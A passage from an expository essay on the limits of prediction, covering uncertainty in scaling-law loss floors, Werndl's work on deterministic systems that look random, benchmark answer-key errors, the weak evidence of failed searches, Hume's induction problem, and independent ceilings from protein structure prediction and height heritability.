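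More runs would reduce the random error, and would eventually distinguish the two curves if one of them were known to follow the true formula. Usually nobody knows the formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training runs with a single power law and with a sum of two. The estimated floor was 1.042 with the single power law and 0.106 with the sum. The estimated exponent also depends on the floor. In the single power law, it was about 0.048 when the floor was constrained to be low and 0.074 when the floor was allowed to be high.

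A narrow error bar does not remove this uncertainty. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports a floor of 1.542 ± 0.005 from a fit to 324 results. The ±0.005 measures how precisely the data determine the floor if the chosen formula is right. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) repeated its runs with new random starting points to check a different source of error. The estimated floors stayed close together, but the paper calls this a limited test and says its procedure is probably "quite noisy".

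Better fitting software does not solve the problem either. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that finds every fit of the Chinchilla formula that is nearly as good as the best one. It divides the possible constants into regions and discards those that cannot contain a good enough fit. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the optimum gave estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75. They also found that the standard method often stops well short of the best fit. On four real sets of results, its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum.

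Barkeshli and colleagues point out that researchers need an extremely accurate value for the floor before they can subtract it and check whether the remaining loss follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Researchers often can't get that value without first fitting the whole curve.

### Hidden order that looks like chance

Even a perfect record of the observations may not show whether chance produced them. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, illustrates this with the baker's system, which moves a particle around a square much as kneading moves a raisin through dough. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. The rule involves no chance, so the particle's position determines its whole future.

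Suppose an observer sees only whether the particle is in the left or right half. Let x be its horizontal position, from 0 to 1. Each step doubles x and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. A particle that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the observer sees right, left, right, right, left. If we write x in binary, the first digit after the point is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and each step removes that digit. The observer therefore reads the digits of the starting position one at a time. For a starting point chosen at random, those digits have exactly the same statistics as flips of a fair coin.

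A predictor that knows the rule but sees only left and right has a loss of 1 bit per step, the same as for a real coin. An instrument that located the particle to one part in a thousand would reveal about ten binary digits of its position, so the predictor could predict about ten steps before it was guessing again. The record of lefts and rights therefore can't show whether a better instrument would help.

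Conversely, for any chance process, Werndl describes a deterministic system that produces the same observations, by assuming that the system's state already contains the entire list of future outcomes. She calls this a cheat, since no scientist would propose such a state. But she also lists deterministic models from science, including colliding hard balls and Lorenz's simple model of the weather, that can produce records just like those of coin tosses or dice. For some deterministic systems, a standard kind of chance process matches the system at any level of accuracy the observer chooses. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013) extends these results from separate time steps to continuous time.

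*Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by the mathematicians Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss. It also reports Werndl's later view that observations aren't the only relevant evidence, since a successful wider theory may favour one description over the other. Quantum physics shows that such evidence can be useful but limited. Experiments based on a theorem by John Bell rule out a large class of theories in which hidden properties determine every result and no influence travels faster than light. But David Bohm's theory, which is deterministic and allows faster-than-light influences, makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, and it implies that nobody can learn enough about the hidden properties to make better ones.

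Whether the world is deterministic therefore matters less than it may seem. Even in a deterministic world, there can be a minimum prediction error that no actual observer could get below, and observations that look purely random may have a hidden cause that a new instrument would reveal.

### What people choose to measure

The evidence about predictability is a biased sample. Scientists prefer problems they can make progress on, and journals rarely publish a failure to find a pattern. Physics textbooks cover planets and pendulums because people found laws for their motion. Judging the world from textbooks therefore makes it seem more regular than it is.

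Forecasting tournaments have the opposite bias: they make the future look less predictable than most of it is. Organisers choose questions on which informed people disagree and leave out those that anyone could answer correctly, such as whether Paris will still be the capital of France next month.

Tests of AI have a further problem, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. People write most of the tests, and their knowledge limits how much the tests can measure. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and 50 of their official answers are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while one that shares all the experts' mistakes but makes no others scores 100%. A better system can therefore get a lower score near the top, and a plateau at 95% would reflect the experts' mistakes rather than a limit on the systems' intelligence.

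Genewein and colleagues discuss two replacements. The first is to automate the writing of tests, for example by having AI systems compete with each other, compress large amounts of data or set each other problems. Competition stays difficult as the systems improve, but a win shows only which system is stronger, not how far either is from perfect play. SuperARC, a 2026 benchmark by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, generates its own tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity, so its makers can always add harder ones. The second is to judge systems by open-ended achievements such as scientific progress, where feedback is rare and noisy. Genewein and colleagues consider designing a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

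### What a failure is worth

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a dataset contains some further pattern, and a research team would find it 80% of the time if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the probability that there is a pattern falls to about 17%, so the failed search is substantial evidence against it. But if present methods would find such a pattern only 1% of the time, the probability falls only to 49.7%. A failed search is therefore almost no evidence against patterns that would take a better learner to find.

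More searches add less evidence when their methods share a blind spot, because they all miss the same thing, as strong Go programs did for years. The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge made similar predictions, so their failures are much weaker evidence than 160 independent failures would be.

A success is much more informative than a failure because it can refute a claimed limit, while no number of failures can prove one. If someone claims that nobody can predict a certain sequence of coin tosses, and a predictor then gets 600 of the next 1,000 right, the claim is almost certainly false, however many earlier predictors failed. Luck alone would produce a score that high less than once in a billion attempts.

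A success is genuine only if the predictor had the same inputs that the claim specified and the answers had not leaked into its training data. Estimates of how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather have changed several times. The dispute over the 30-day forecasts made with hindsight is about whether they count as genuine successes.

Refuting one proposed limit also does not rule out others. A predictor that gets 60% of the coin tosses right may already be the best possible. The claim that improvement has no limit is as hard to prove by observation as any particular limit, because every record of improvement covers a finite time and ends at a finite score.

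### The future may differ from the past

All these arguments rely on the assumption that the world will go on working as it has so far. In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify this assumption. Logic alone can't, because there is no contradiction in supposing that bread will stop being nourishing tomorrow. Experience can't either. Anyone who argues that regularities will continue because they usually have in the past is already assuming that the future will be like the past.

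Solomonoff's ideal predictor has the same problem. Suppose one law holds forever and another matches it until midnight tonight, then changes. Both fit the data so far equally well, so the predictor assigns the first a higher probability only because its program is probably shorter.

In practice, trends regularly break. The number of airline passengers worldwide rose every year from 2010 to 2019 and then fell by about 60% in 2020. A better forecaster might have given more weight to the risk of a pandemic, but the passenger figures alone contained no warning of one.

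Hume's argument applies equally to optimists and sceptics. A long run of falling losses does not guarantee that losses will keep falling, and a carefully measured ceiling may move if the process behind the data changes. In practice everyone relies on induction, including people who accept Hume's argument. The argument gives no particular reason to expect either a limit or endless improvement.

### Ceilings from independent evidence

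Researchers can still learn a lot about limits, mainly by estimating them independently of the learner they are judging. The cleanest way is to use an artificial source of data whose entropy is known. In the experiments by Finzi and colleagues with hidden starting cells, the lowest possible loss was known in advance, so it was obvious when a network had not reached it. Researchers can also use such sources to test whether a method of extrapolation finds the lowest possible loss before applying it to real text. A method that fails this test deserves little trust elsewhere, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on text, which no one knows how to imitate with a simple artificial source.

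Agreement between methods is also useful if they don't share a weakness. Shannon's guessing game and Cover and King's betting game gave similar values for English, but both relied on human readers, and language models have since achieved roughly half that loss on other texts. Agreement between people, neural networks and compression programs would be stronger evidence, because they fail in different ways.

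Protein structure shows why an independent estimate is useful. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The chemist Christian Anfinsen found that some unfolded proteins refold correctly on their own in a test tube, so their amino acid sequence must contain most of the information about the shape. In CASP, a contest held since 1994, teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, because measurements of the same protein also differ slightly.

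For about a decade, until 2016, the best teams typically scored around 40 or less on the hardest proteins. The laboratory comparison showed that much higher scores were possible, and Anfinsen's experiments suggested that the inputs already contained the necessary information. Without this evidence, the scores might have seemed close to the limit. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall. Close to 90, part of the remaining difference between predicted and measured structures comes from the measurements, and a higher score no longer clearly means a better prediction.

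For height, researchers estimated the ceiling on prediction from DNA years before any predictor came near it. Identical twins share practically all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Height correlates at roughly 0.9 between identical twins and about 0.5 between fraternal twins. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, the difference of 0.4 reflects half of the genetic influence. Doubling it gives a heritability of 0.8, the share of the variance in height that genetic differences account for. A predictor that uses only DNA should therefore not get an R² much above 0.8 in that population.

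By 2010, researchers had identified about 50 genetic variants that affect height, which together explained about 5% of the variance. Jian Yang and colleagues then compared almost 4,000 unrelated people and measured whether pairs with slightly more similar DNA also had slightly more similar heights. This method works without identifying the variants responsible, so it requires far fewer people. They estimated that common variants together account for about 45% of the variance. If they were right, most of the gap between 5% and 45% existed because earlier studies had too little data, and larger studies would close it.

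In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues published a study of height in 5.4 million people. They found about 12,000 genetic variants, which explained around 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry. The predictor came close to the 45% ceiling that a different method had estimated twelve years earlier, which is much better evidence of a limit than a plateau alone would have been. The same variants explained only 10 to 20% of the variance among people of other ancestries, mainly because most of the participants were European.

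The gap between 45% and the 80% estimated from twins probably comes in large part from rare variants, which the 2010 method mostly missed, so a predictor with each person's complete DNA could do better. Both figures depend on the population studied. In a country where only some children had enough to eat, differences in diet would account for more of the variance in height and DNA for less. Both figures also apply only to predictions from DNA, so a predictor that added each person's height at age 9 could do better.
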